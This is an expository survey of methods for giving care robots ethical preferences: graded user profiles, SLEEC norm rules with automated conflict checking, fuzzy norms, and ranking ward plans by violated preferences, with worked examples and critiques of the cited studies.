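All the grades in Alice's example are added, but the ward mission shows how subtraction works. Suppose Mara gives a 4 to receiving care on time, a 3 to letting people rest and a 5 to keeping cameras out of bedrooms. She is asleep and her medicine is due. If R2 goes in, the score is 4 − 3 = 1. If R1 goes in with its camera, the score is 4 − 3 − 5 = −4. If R2 waits, Mara can rest but her medicine is late, so the score is 3 − 4 = −1. Sending R2 in correctly scores higher than sending R1, but it also scores higher than waiting, even though Mara has said she does not want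 to be woken.

### Questionnaires about character

Memon and colleagues imagine an app in which users grade their dispositions for each context and can reuse the profile with any compatible robot, but they do not collect profiles from real people. The system can come with default grades for its field, such as health care, which users then adjust. Defaults save a lot of work, but many users will probably leave them unchanged, so their profiles will mostly reflect the developer's ethics.

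In its older project, EXOSOUL, the group first tried to derive default profiles from personality. In *Exosoul* (2022), Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues analysed questionnaires from 317 University of L'Aquila students with an average age of 20.5. The students answered questions on seven traits, including idealism, honesty and narcissism, and reported how often they did things such as using a friend's photo without permission or reading a website's privacy policy.

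A clustering algorithm, which groups people with similar answers, put 210 students in a group the researchers called "virtuous" and 107 in one they called "opportunist". The virtuous students reported fewer privacy violations and copyright infringements, and slightly more caution online. A statistical check assigned 98 percent of students to the correct group, but it used the same traits that had defined the groups, so it does not measure how well the groups predict behaviour. According to calculations from the published statistics, group membership accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in privacy violations, 9 percent in copyright infringements and 2 percent in caution, which is too little for a robot to rely on when making decisions for an individual.

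The project soon changed its method. In *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) cite the "poor predictive powers" of the earlier questionnaire and conclude that personality labels do not determine how people will act in specific circumstances. They also disliked assigning people a moral label in advance.

### Questionnaires about choices

The new questionnaire describes 13 everyday situations. In one, the queue machine at a post office breaks down as you are leaving, a clerk starts writing numbers by hand, and you must decide whether to stop and help. For each situation, participants answer yes or no, then rate from 1 to 5 how much their choice depended on the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, their personal experience and respect for the law.

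Of 122 participants, 88 completed the questionnaire, in an average of 26 minutes. In one scenario, meant to test respect for the law, participants were asked whether they would steal fruit from an unattended private park with its gate open. Seventy-six of the 88 said no and gave the law an average weight of 4.04 as a reason. Alfieri and colleagues think this shows the scenario works, but the same people gave personal experience 4.01, so the scenario hardly separates the two reasons. The researchers acknowledge that personal experience scores high in general and is not very informative, and they plan to split it into two questions. They did not test whether the answers predict what people do.

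In their 2024 paper, Donati and colleagues wanted to identify dispositions from such answers, but needed a way to tell whether a person's reasons fitted her choice. They assumed that a "moral oracle" could do this. The 2026 paper replaces the oracle with a calculation. The questionnaire's designer describes each situation with true-or-false conditions, such as "private property" and "no one observing", and gives each action four numbers, one each for consequences to others, consequences to oneself, social norms and personal experience.

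In the example that Donati and colleagues work through, the designer gives taking the fruit the numbers (1, 4, 1, 3). A user says she would take it and gives her reasons as (1, 5, 1, 5). The software takes the smaller number in each position and adds these up, then divides by the sum of the larger ones:

(1 + 4 + 1 + 3) / (1 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 9/12 = 0.75

The threshold in the example is 0.7, so the software accepts her answer as consistent and records a disposition to choose this kind of action in this kind of situation. With a threshold of 0.8, it would record nothing.

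Another user might take the fruit because it would otherwise rot, and give her reasons as (5, 1, 3, 4). Her answer scores 6/16, or about 0.38, and the software discards it even though she has a clear moral reason. So the test partly measures whether the user thinks like the designer. Donati and colleagues allow for numbers tailored to the individual, which would help, but someone would first have to find each person's numbers.

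In a new situation, the software could apply the recorded disposition whose conditions match most closely. For example, if a user has chosen similar actions in similar situations, the software might offer her place in a queue to a person in a wheelchair. Donati and colleagues leave the matching method to the people who build or configure each system.

The robots in the lift example need grades, which these recorded choices do not yet provide. A disposition from the questionnaire links a situation and a set of options to one choice, whereas RobEthiChor requires a number for each disposition. Neither Donati and colleagues nor Memon and colleagues give a rule for converting the choices into grades.

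### Predicting privacy choices

The project's best predictive results concern privacy. In *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society*, Di Ruscio, Inverardi and colleagues (2022) reused a small dataset from a survey and simulation of a fitness app, with 444 questions and other data entries. The app's users had placed themselves in one of four categories, such as "unconcerned" or "fence-sitter".

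These self-descriptions were almost useless for predicting a user's category. A neural network given the answers always scored below 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. About 96 percent of users gave answers very similar to those of someone who had chosen a different category.

Di Ruscio and colleagues therefore grouped users by their answers instead, into "inattentive", "attentive" and "solicitous" clusters. The network assigned users to these clusters with scores of 0.76 to 0.85. This improvement is not surprising, since the clusters came from the same kind of data.

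Predicting settings the software has not seen is a more useful test. The researchers' recommender system, PisaRec, finds similar users in the same cluster and recommends the settings they chose. When PisaRec was given half of a user's settings, up to 85 percent of its recommendations matched the user's choices. When it was given only a tenth, the best result was 70 percent. It would therefore be least reliable for new users, who need the most help.

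PisaRec predicts privacy choices mostly from other privacy choices, not from broader moral attitudes. Di Ruscio and colleagues hoped that general questions would separate users better than questions about fitness, because a general profile could then work across many apps. They conclude that general questions plus six broadly worded questions about the app work best. But in their measurements, the full set of app questions produced tighter clusters, so the case for a general profile is weaker than they suggest.

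### Language models and observed behaviour

A system could also ask a language model to interpret what people say about their choices. In *Advancing Automated Ethical Profiling in SE*, Migliarini, Memon and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models 30 ethically charged scenarios. Each model named the ethical theory that best fitted an action, judged whether the action was acceptable and explained its answer. The researchers compared these answers with those of expert ethicists. On average, the models had a consistency rate of 73.3 percent on the theory and an agreement rate of 86.7 percent on acceptability.

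Newer models would probably match ethicists' judgments more often, but that doesn't mean they would match Mara's. Migliarini and colleagues found that disagreements were concentrated in ethically ambiguous cases. A personal profile matters most in those cases because reasonable people differ on them.

The original EXOSOUL plan was to start with a default profile and refine it from the user's data, with the user confirming the software's choices. Alfieri and colleagues kept this idea in 2023 and wrote that the profile must be constantly updated as the person uses the system. Donati and colleagues want to use inductive logic programming, a method that infers general rules from examples, to learn how a person's dispositions apply in new situations.

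However, observed behaviour does not always reflect a person's preferences. Di Ruscio and colleagues describe a traveller who wants to buy a train ticket on her phone and refuses all data collection. The page works badly and her train is about to arrive, so she goes back and accepts the "strictly necessary" option, which allows more tracking than she realizes. Software that learned from her last click would record a preference she does not have. The same could happen on the ward if Tom accepts a robot escort because the nurse looks busy. The robot would do better to ask him whether he would choose that again before it changes his profile.

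### Can the grades be added?

Adding grades requires more assumptions than ranking them. Bob's emergency alone outranks Alice's injury, so his claim to the lift does not depend on addition. Any positive numbers in the same order would give the same result.

But suppose that Bob has no flight to catch and is travelling with a pet. By Alice's grades, his claim scores 2 + 2 = 4 and her injury scores 3, so her robot gives him the lift. Numbering the same five levels from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 changes this outcome without any change in Alice's views. Bob's claim then scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Alice's injury also scores 2, so her robot no longer gives way.

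In 2024, Donati and colleagues treated the 1-to-5 ratings in their questionnaire as an interval scale, on which each step is the same size. Equal steps would not be enough here, because when one claim activates two dispositions and the other activates one, the result also depends on where zero is. A grade of 4 would have to mean that a disposition matters exactly twice as much as one graded 2, and people filling in an app are unlikely to grade so precisely.

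Whoever writes the list of dispositions can strengthen a claim by splitting it into more categories, without any user changing a grade. For their tests, Memon and colleagues wrote 17 dispositions, with separate entries for injury, disability and general medical need. A broken leg might activate all three, and the patient's claim would then count three times.

Memon and colleagues acknowledge that their way of modelling preferences may be too specific to their system and is not a general method or a contribution in its own right. They chose graded descriptions because software can calculate with them and ordinary users can understand them. They would like to replace these descriptions with a more structured language, perhaps one based on SLEEC rules.

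### Does one person's 5 mean another's 5?

In the lift example, it does not matter much whether Alice's grades can be compared with Bob's, because each robot compares both claims using only its own user's grades. Memon and colleagues link their scoring to utilitarianism, the view that the right action does the most good overall. But a utilitarian would add up the effects on both people, whereas each robot adds up only what its own user thinks is important.

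A planner for the whole ward would have to compare people's grades. If Tom gives everything a 5 and Mara gives a 5 only to the camera, adding their grades favours Tom. The planner could give each patient the same number of points to distribute, but that assumes that all patients care equally strongly overall.

Using one person's grades for both claims also has a drawback. Alice's grade for "give precedence to injured people" determines both how much she cares about other people's injuries and how much her own injury counts. If she wants injured strangers to go first but would not ask for the same treatment, she cannot record that preference. If she gives injury a 5, her robot will claim that priority for her whenever she is hurt.

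### Can people state their ethics in advance?

The privacy study suggests that people are poor at describing their own attitudes in general terms. Scenarios avoid some of this problem by asking what someone would do in a concrete case, but people don't have to carry out what they choose. Many who say they would help the clerk might walk past on a busy day.

Donati and colleagues assume that people behave consistently in similar situations, though they admit this may be false. If a helpful person acts selfishly, they presume that something interfered with her disposition. This is often reasonable, but it makes a wrong profile hard to detect, because the system can attribute any contrary behaviour to interference.

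People's choices may also depend on what else is available. Donati and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses an apple from an apple, a peach and a pear, but a peach if there is no pear. Their model can represent this, unlike a fixed grade for each disposition, because it records each choice together with the options. On the ward, Tom might prefer to wait for the nurse if the only alternative is R2, but accept R2 if R1, which has a camera, is also an option.

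### What happens when a profile is wrong?

One wrong grade can change a decision. Suppose Alice would give emergencies a 1, but her profile records a 5. Her robot then gives up the lift to Bob, although with the correct grade his claim would score 3, the same as hers, and the robot should not give way. Alice would lose only a few minutes, but she might never know why. As with a wrong consent record, checking the software would not reveal the mistake.

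Memon and colleagues offer several safeguards. The robots must always follow the law and other binding rules. If they cannot agree, they fall back on a rule such as first come, first served. Their normal controllers can overrule a negotiation in an emergency, and where possible the robots can hand the decision to Alice and Bob. These measures limit the damage from a bad profile, but handing over the decision helps only if something prompts the robot to do it. Nothing prompts the robots in the lift example, because they reach an agreement.

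It is unknown how often profiles would be wrong. The researchers invented the ten users in their tests and wrote their profiles themselves, and they list the lack of real profiles as a limitation. They plan to study whether real users accept the system and what social effects it has.

A profile can also be accurate but objectionable, for example if a patient wants robots to give way only to people of his own religion. Donati and colleagues reply that recording a preference does not mean endorsing it, and that built-in rules would stop robots from acting on unlawful ones. They accept that this protection depends on how good the law is.

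Memon and colleagues also treat moral preferences as soft constraints, which other considerations can outweigh. This keeps a mistaken grade from blocking a task completely, but it also weakens correct grades. Mara's wish to sleep, for example, lost to her wish for timely medicine by a few points, and enough reasons to send R1 into her room could outweigh her 5 against cameras in the same way. Because none of the grades means "never", whoever helps Mara fill in her profile needs to ask which of her wishes are absolute and enter those as hard constraints.

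## Writing shared norms as rules and checking them for conflicts

An ethical profile describes one person, but robots also affect people who have no profile, such as the visitor in the corridor. Norms that apply to everyone on a ward need a different form, and the most developed is the SLEEC rule. Researchers in York, Toronto and elsewhere have built a language for these rules and tools that check whether a robot could obey all of them at once.

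### From a principle to a rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method for turning abstract principles into instructions for a robot. For example, a robot in adult care can respect a person's dignity by using her preferred title (a social norm), keeping her personal information confidential (legal), letting her make her own tea if she wants to (ethical), leaving doors open so that she can move around (empathetic) and helping her put on religious clothing (cultural). Townsend and colleagues expect empathy from the designers, who have to imagine how the robot's behaviour will affect people, and do not try to give it to the robot.

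*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to ALMI, a prototype home-care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. ALMI helps its user cook pasta and calls for help if the user falls or a smoke detector goes off. The project team chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

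One of ALMI's rules starts from the principle of autonomy. A robot cannot detect autonomy, so the stakeholders choose a more concrete proxy, the person's assent to a call for help. They then match this proxy to one of the robot's capabilities, voice recognition, which provides a true-or-false value called "humanAssents". Finally, they decide what the robot should do with this information and write a rule: after a fall, call for help unless the person does not assent.

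A confused person may refuse help that she would normally want, and the robot may mishear her. Checking the rules would not reveal either mistake, just as it would not reveal a wrong consent record.

Sometimes the stakeholders find that a rule needs a capability the robot does not have, or that a capability such as a camera creates more problems than it solves. They then revise the robot's design and try again. If they cannot find a workable combination, Calinescu and colleagues recommend stopping the project, which they count as a good outcome. Townsend and colleagues think discussion gives the rules legitimacy but may also reveal deeper disagreements, some of which people will have to accept. A hospital would still need someone to decide what the robots do while those disagreements remain.

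### The SLEEC language

A specification in the SLEEC language begins with definitions. An event happens at a single moment, such as a fall or a call for help. A measure is a value that the robot can read whenever it needs to, such as whether a person is nearby. The rules then have this form:

```
when Event and condition then Response within time
unless condition then OtherResponse
```

The condition after "and", the deadline and the exception, which researchers call a defeater, are all optional. A writer can put "not" before a response to forbid it and add "otherwise" to say what the robot should do if it misses a deadline. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, require a time limit on every prohibition, because without one a single event could permanently disable an action.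 They developed the wording with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who strongly preferred "unless" to the alternatives because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

A hospital could write a shared version of the camera rule like this:

```
when EnterRoom then TurnCameraOff unless patientConsents
```

This rule is much easier to read than the temporal logic formula, but it means something different. The formula applied at every moment, while under the definitions in Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, the robot reads the measures at the moment of the event. If Mara consents when R1 enters and changes her mind five minutes later, the rule does not require R1 to do anything. The hospital would need another rule for the event "ConsentWithdrawn".

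Each set of rules also describes a single agent. R1 and R2 could both have the camera rule, but a team norm, such as "only one robot at a time in a patient's room", would need extra events or measures that let each robot track what the other is doing.

### Nested exceptions

Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Getir Yaman and colleagues give this rule for a firefighting drone:

```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
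unless personNearby then GoHome
unless temperature > 35
```

The drone sounds an alarm when it starts filming. If someone is nearby, it flies home instead, because a loud alarm close to a person is antisocial. If the temperature is above 35°C, there is probably a fire, so the drone may film without sounding the alarm or flying home.

Suppose it is 40°C and nobody is nearby. Calinescu and colleagues give priority to the outermost exception that applies, which here is the one about temperature, so the drone need not sound the alarm. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, instead treat each exception as a qualification of the one before it. The temperature then matters only if someone is nearby, so the drone has to sound the alarm.

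In the standard example in this literature, a care robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless she is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them anyway. The example does not show the difference between the two interpretations, because the robot opens the curtains under both if she is dressed and highly distressed. Lawyers and ethicists who approve a rule because it reads like English may therefore not know which version they have approved. It would be safer to show them what the robot does in every combination of conditions, which is only four cases for two exceptions.

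### A smoke alarm after a fall

Two of ALMI's rules conflict. With a shortened event name, they are:

```
R2  when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallSupport within 2 minutes
R3  when HumanOnFloor then CallSupport within 4 minutes
    unless not humanAssents
    then not CallSupport within 4 minutes
```

Suppose that the person falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call. R3 then forbids a call from minute 0 to minute B, where B is the length of the ban. If the smoke alarm goes off at minute s, R2 requires a call between s and s + 2. Both periods include their endpoints. The robot can obey both rules if some part of the two minutes after the alarm falls outside the ban. It cannot do so if the ban covers all of them, which happens when s + 2 ≤ B. The alarm times that cause a conflict are therefore:

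0 ≤ s ≤ B − 2

| Length of ban | Alarm times for which no call obeys both rules |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | From 0 to 2 minutes after the fall |
| 3 minutes | From 0 to 1 minute after the fall |
| 2 minutes | Only at the moment of the fall |
| Less than 2 minutes | None |

Calinescu and colleagues list the ban as four minutes in their table of rules but three minutes in their discussion. They also write that an alarm within three minutes of the fall causes the conflict, which would be true if the ban lasted five minutes. With a four-minute ban, if the alarm goes off after two and a half minutes, the robot can wait until the ban ends and still call in time.

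Their solution is to shorten the ban to one minute. This works if the alarm comes after a single fall, but not always if it comes before. Suppose the alarm goes off at 0:00, and the person falls at 1:30 and refuses help before the robot has called. R2 requires a call by 2:00, but the ban lasts until 2:30. The robot could have avoided this conflict by calling as soon as the alarm went off.

Repeated fall reports are a more serious problem. If the robot's software reports "HumanOnFloor" once a minute while the person lies there refusing help, each report starts a new ban on calling. Reports at minutes 0, 1 and 2 rule out a call until minute 3. If the alarm goes off at minute 0.5, the robot has to call by minute 2.5, but the bans cover that whole period. The definitions should therefore state that the event occurs only once per fall.

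Shortening the ban also weakens the protection R3 was meant to give, because after one minute no rule prevents the robot from calling for help against the person's wishes. ALMI has one event for all emergency calls, but someone who refuses an ambulance has not refused the fire brigade, and a fire may endanger the neighbours too. It may be better to use separate events for ambulance and fire brigade calls. The rules would then no longer conflict, and the ban could be as long as the stakeholders thought right.

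### Checking pairs of rules

A conflict like the one between R2 and R3 is easy to miss in a long list of rules, so researchers have automated the search. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) presents one tool for this, SLEEC-TK. It translates the rules into tock-CSP, a notation that describes a system by the sequences of events it can go through, with an event called "tock" marking the passing of each unit of time. A model checker called FDR then searches for sequences in which the rules conflict.

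Suppose that one tock is a minute and that the alarm goes off immediately after the fall. After two tocks, R2 allows no more tocks until the robot calls, but R3 allows no call until more tocks have passed. Nothing can happen next, which is called a deadlock. FDR reports the deadlock and the sequence of events that led to it. It can also detect when one rule makes another redundant, because a robot that obeys the first always obeys the second.

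Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP because it also lets engineers check a robot's design against the rules. But the method compares rules in pairs, and three rules can conflict even if every pair is compatible. For example, a ward might have these:

- When the medicine round starts, R1 enters Mara's room within 45 minutes.
- When R1 enters a room, it starts its camera.
- When the medicine round starts, R1 does not start its camera within 60 minutes.

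Once a medicine round starts, R1 can obey any two of these rules but not all three. It can enter and film, enter without filming, or stay out.

FDR's reports are also hard for non-specialists to understand. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) shows one that consists of a fall, two readings of the emergency level and a series of tock events. The paper's tool uses a language model to explain the problem in plain English and suggest two ways to fix it.

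Two small groups of experts in fields such as law and ethics tested the tool. Each group had 25 minutes to repair four faulty rules. With the language model, one group finished in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25. When the groups swapped tasks and worked without it, each fixed two of the four rules before time ran out. The language model probably helped, but both groups used it first, so they may have been more tired when they worked without it. The participants also found that its suggestions sometimes had the wrong syntax.

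### Checking a whole set of rules

Feng and colleagues check all the rules together. Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates them into an extended form of first-order logic in which each occurrence of an event is an object with a time. R2, for example, becomes "for every alarm there is a call such that alarm.time ≤ call.time ≤ alarm.time + 2". A solver then searches for a combination of events and measures that satisfies the formulas, or proves that none exists.

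The tool checks for five kinds of problem, called well-formedness issues. In the definitions below, L(Rules) is the set of behaviours that obey every rule, and r is one of the rules.

| Issue | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | No behaviour in L(Rules) triggers r | One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it for 40 |
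| Situational conflict | After some events that break no rule, r applies and no continuation obeys every rule | A smoke alarm goes off just after a fall |
| Redundancy | L(Rules without r) ⊆ L(Rules) | A 30-minute limit for opening the curtains adds nothing if other rules already ensure that they open within 20 |
| Insufficiency | L(Rules) ∩ L(c) ≠ ∅, where c is a harmful behaviour | The rules allow the robot to film a patient who has refused |
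| Over-restrictiveness | L(Rules) ∩ L(p) = ∅, where p is a desirable behaviour | The robot has to call help within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of calling, so it cannot stay for 30 |

Four of these checks test whether a set of behaviours is empty. For example, a rule is redundant if the solver finds no behaviour that obeys all the other rules but breaks this one. Situational conflicts are harder to detect because the solver has to find a history that has no acceptable continuation. LEGOS-SLEEC finds conflicts where one rule directly blocks the response that another requires, but it may miss some that arise through a chain of rules.

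The checks for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness cover only the harmful and desirable behaviours that people list for the tool, so the solver will not check for a harm that nobody thought to list.

ALMI's fall rule is over-restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so R3 forbids a call when she needs one most. The robot could still call after the ban ends, so the desirable behaviour should include a deadline, such as help within two minutes. Calinescu and colleagues change the exception so that it applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot then needs a way to tell whether she is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction.

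### What the checks found

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine cases, including ALMI, a robot that helps people dress, a hospital triage system and a drone that looks for tree diseases. Eight people (an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers) wrote 233 rules for these cases. They reviewed the rules by hand, and the tool then checked them in less than a minute per case.

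The results for the individual cases add up to 68 genuine issues: 38 insufficiencies, 20 situational conflicts, eight redundancies and two cases of over-restrictiveness. The paper's abstract gives a total of 62, and Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, later reported 40 issues in 233 rules, so the exact number is unclear. By any of these counts, careful experts had missed dozens of problems. Each situational conflict involved only two or three rules and arose only under particular conditions, which explains why people reading through a list would overlook it.

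The people who wrote the rules also judged whether the issues were genuine, and they dismissed six more as spurious. They were all co-authors of the paper, though they had no part in developing the method. This matters little for the conflicts, which follow logically from the rules, but more for the insufficiencies, because someone has to decide whether a behaviour is harmful. For example, the group debated whether patients should be able to disconnect the sensors that monitor their health, which a patient might well see as a right.

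To fix the problems, the stakeholders mostly added rules (60 percent of changes) or refined existing ones (23 percent). They rarely deleted any, so a rule set is likely to grow with each round of checking, and each new rule can conflict with the old ones. Running the checks after every change would therefore make sense, and the stakeholders said they would have liked to use the tool while writing.

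Kolyakov and colleagues improved the tool's explanations by leaving out measures unrelated to the problem. For situational conflicts, this removed more than 80 percent of the displayed values. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved problems faster with the new version, though some of the difference was due to its better editor.

### Classical logic and state machines

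Troquard and colleagues, who include three members of the L'Aquila group, translate SLEEC rules into ordinary propositional logic. They interpret "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", and "in which case C" adds "if B, then C". Let a mean that the user asks the robot to open the curtains, d that she is dressed and h that she is highly distressed. The robot may have an obligation to open them (o), not to open them (n) or to explain why not (s). The curtain rule becomes:

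(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Given the current facts, a SAT solver, a standard program for such formulas, can work out the robot's obligations. Troquard and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to be fast for every set of rules. This is unlikely to matter for sets like those of Feng and colleagues, which have at most 39 rules.

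This simple translation leaves out deadlines, so it cannot show that a one-minute ban is safer than a four-minute one. It also treats "must open" and "must not open" as unrelated statements. If two rules led to both, the solver would accept them unless an engineer had added a formula to exclude the combination.

Troquard and colleagues also write the rule as a logic program, which treats anything it cannot establish as false. If there is no information on whether the user is dressed, the program treats her as undressed and keeps the curtains closed, which is a sensible precaution. But if there is no information on her distress, it treats her as not highly distressed, so a broken sensor could leave a distressed person in the dark.

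Engineers can also write the rules as an abstract state machine, which stores the current situation as a set of values and, at each step, applies every rule whose condition is true. If the smoke rule sets "call" to yes and the fall rule sets it to no in the same step, the updates conflict and the machine cannot continue. Deadlines can be stored as timers. The model is well suited to enforcing rules during a mission because it runs step by step alongside a robot. But running it reveals a conflict only when the conflict occurs, so engineers still need to check the rules beforehand.

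### Norms that hold by degree

Words like "dressed" and "highly distressed" are vague, and all the methods so far require someone to turn them into yes-or-no conditions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user decides how much each kind of clothing contributes to being dressed. A dress scores 1, sleepwear 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a T-shirt 0.4 and socks 0.1. She sets the threshold at 0.8, so a person in a T-shirt and trousers counts as dressed, with a score of 0.9. Extra pairs of socks make no difference, because only the highest score in each category counts.

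The software estimates distress from the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It sorts each of these into three overlapping levels, which gives 81 combinations, and a table assigns low, medium or high distress to each combination. The software then averages the results, giving more weight to the combinations that fit the person best. In the example, the result is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains although the user is undressed.

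This method lets people define "dressed" for themselves, which is useful because standards of modesty vary. But the robot still has to either open the curtains or leave them closed, so the cut-off is sharp, as it was with the nurse's tiredness. The measurements are also a poor guide to distress, since a fever or exercise could raise several of them. Assadi and Inverardi work through an example but do not test the method on people.

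The paper's formula and its published algorithm can give different results. Suppose a user gives both T-shirts and skirts a score of 0.4. The formula adds the two scores to get 0.8, which classifies her as dressed. The algorithm adds only distinct values, so it counts 0.4 once and classifies her as undressed.

### Shared rules and individual profiles

Shared rules protect people who have not told the robots anything. For example, a hospital rule that robots do not record visitors would apply to every visitor. Rules can also forbid an action for a set period, and anyone can read them and object, which is harder with the grades in a private profile.

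However, the protection depends on who writes the rules. Calinescu and colleagues want users to take part, but none of the eight people who wrote the rules for Feng and colleagues took part as a patient or carer. The ethicist and the lawyer might never have thought of a rule about waking people for their medicine, which is among Mara's main concerns.

A rule can take such preferences into account. In an example by Troquard and colleagues, a post office normally serves people in order of arrival. But if the next person has chosen to give priority to people with a certain disability, the post office first serves anyone further back who has that disability and has chosen to accept priority. Ana is next, with number 3, and gives priority to blind people. Luc is blind, has number 5 and wants priority, so the system calls Luc and thanks Ana. If Luc had not asked for priority, the system would have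 called Ana.

The rule is the same for everyone, but its effect depends on each person's choices. It also treats giving priority and accepting it as separate choices. This solves a problem with the profiles in the lift example, where Alice could not let injured strangers go first without claiming the same priority for herself. On the ward, "patientConsents" could work the same way, with the hospital deciding that consent matters and each patient deciding whether to give it.

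Even so, SLEEC rules don't come in degrees. If a rule about giving medicine on time conflicts with one about letting patients sleep, the stakeholders have to foresee the conflict and write an exception that settles it for every patient. A profile can provide an answer in situations nobody foresaw, and that answer can differ for each patient. As Mara's case showed, though, it may not be the one the patient wants.

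## Ranking plans by the preferences they violate

Sometimes every plan breaks a shared rule or somebody's preference, and the software still has to choose one. It can reject any plan that violates a given preference, count the violation as a penalty against the plan, or consider preferences in order of priority. The method it uses can affect what the robots do, even if people's preferences stay the same.

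### Filters

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extended ethical principles for judging single actions to whole plans. Each plan is either permissible or impermissible, so the permissible plans aren't ranked, and sometimes no plan is permissible. One remedy is to loosen the test. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* includes a version of the Golden Rule that permits an action if it lowers nobody's expected value by more than a tolerance, τ.

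A filter may also reject the plan that everyone wants. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home whose software applied the principle of double effect, a rule from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The developers gave "lights on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10. Then they tested a fire at night. People needed the lights to find their way out, so the software treated a bad effect as the means to a good one and ruled out the evacuation. Adding the values would have given +9 and allowed it. The developers could not agree on a solution when they first published the system. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a later side effect of the lights, rather than as part of the means of escape.

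Filters work better for practical limits. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) first discard every strategy that is expected to exceed a budget, then choose the most ethical of the rest. Without the budget, software that manages a company's investments might give money to charity until the company was bankrupt. The ward's 45-minute deadline can filter plans in the same way.

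### Three plans for the ward

Suppose a planner has found three ways to deliver Mara's medicine and get Tom to physiotherapy. Mara gives a 5 to keeping cameras out of her room and a 2 to her rest, and Tom gives a 2 to having a human escort. For simplicity, the planner treats their grades as comparable.

| Plan | What happens | Time | Broken preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | R1 uses its camera to leave the medicine by Mara's bed without waking her, while the nurse walks with Tom | 20 minutes | No camera (5) |
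| B | R2 wakes Mara and the nurse helps her take the medicine, while R1 goes with Tom | 24 minutes | Rest (2), human escort (2) |
| C | R2 waits for the nurse to return from walking with Tom, and she takes the medicine in quietly | 50 minutes | None |

If the deadline is a hard constraint, it excludes C, the only plan that respects everyone's wishes. The planner could choose between A and B in several ways:

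- Counting broken preferences favours A, which breaks one, over B, which breaks two. The grades make no difference.
- Comparing the gravest violations first favours B. The planner starts at grade 5, where A breaks one preference and B breaks none, so it never reaches the lower grades or the times. B would still win if it took 44 minutes.
- A weighted sum converts grades into minutes. If one grade point is worth w minutes, A costs 20 + 5w and B costs 24 + 4w. The costs are equal when w = 4. Below that A is cheaper, and above it B is.

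For example, A ranks first at w = 3, with a total of 35 to B's 36, but B ranks first at w = 5, with 44 to A's 45. Neither patient has said how many minutes a grade point is worth, so whoever sets w effectively decides whether R1 films Mara.

With a soft deadline, C is an option again. If being late counts as breaking one more preference, with a grade of 2, C has a cost of 50 + 2w.

| Method | Hard deadline | Soft deadline of grade 2 |
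|---|---|---|
| Counting | A | A and C tie |
| Gravest violation first | B | C |
| Weighted sum | A if w is below 4, B if above | A if w is below 4, B from 4 to 13, C above 13 |

The choice of plan depends on the deadline's grade. If the grade is 3, the gravest-first method chooses B again, and C wins the weighted sum only when w is above 26. If it is 4 or more, C never wins the weighted sum, because it is slower than B and its penalty is at least as large. The right grade depends on the medicine. Five minutes may not matter for a vitamin tablet but may matter for a drug that Mara must take at a fixed time.

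### Ethical rules as costs in PDDL

Many planners read their problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, proposed an extension that lets users state both strong and soft constraints and goals. The soft ones affect the plan's quality score, which the user defines. With w = 5, the ward's score could be:

```
(:metric minimize
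  (+ (total-time)
     (* 25 (is-violated no-camera))
     (* 10 (is-violated rest))
     (* 10 (is-violated human-escort))))
```

Each name refers to a preference that the user defined elsewhere in the file, for example that R1 never films in Mara's room. The planner then looks for the plan with the lowest total, which is plan B, with a total of 44.

Jedwabny (2021), in *Generating preferred plans with ethical features*, added ethical rules to this approach. Each rule connects what happens in a plan to ethically charged features, such as dishonesty, and users state which features matter more. Software translates the rules into soft goals in PDDL. Jedwabny designed the rules to express several ethical theories and combine their strengths.

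Many planners can't handle soft goals directly but can minimize the total cost of a plan's actions. A common solution is to add bookkeeping actions at the end of the plan. For each preference, the planner must either confirm at zero cost that the plan has respected it or give it up and add a penalty to the total. The lowest-cost plan then balances the penalties against the cost of the real actions.

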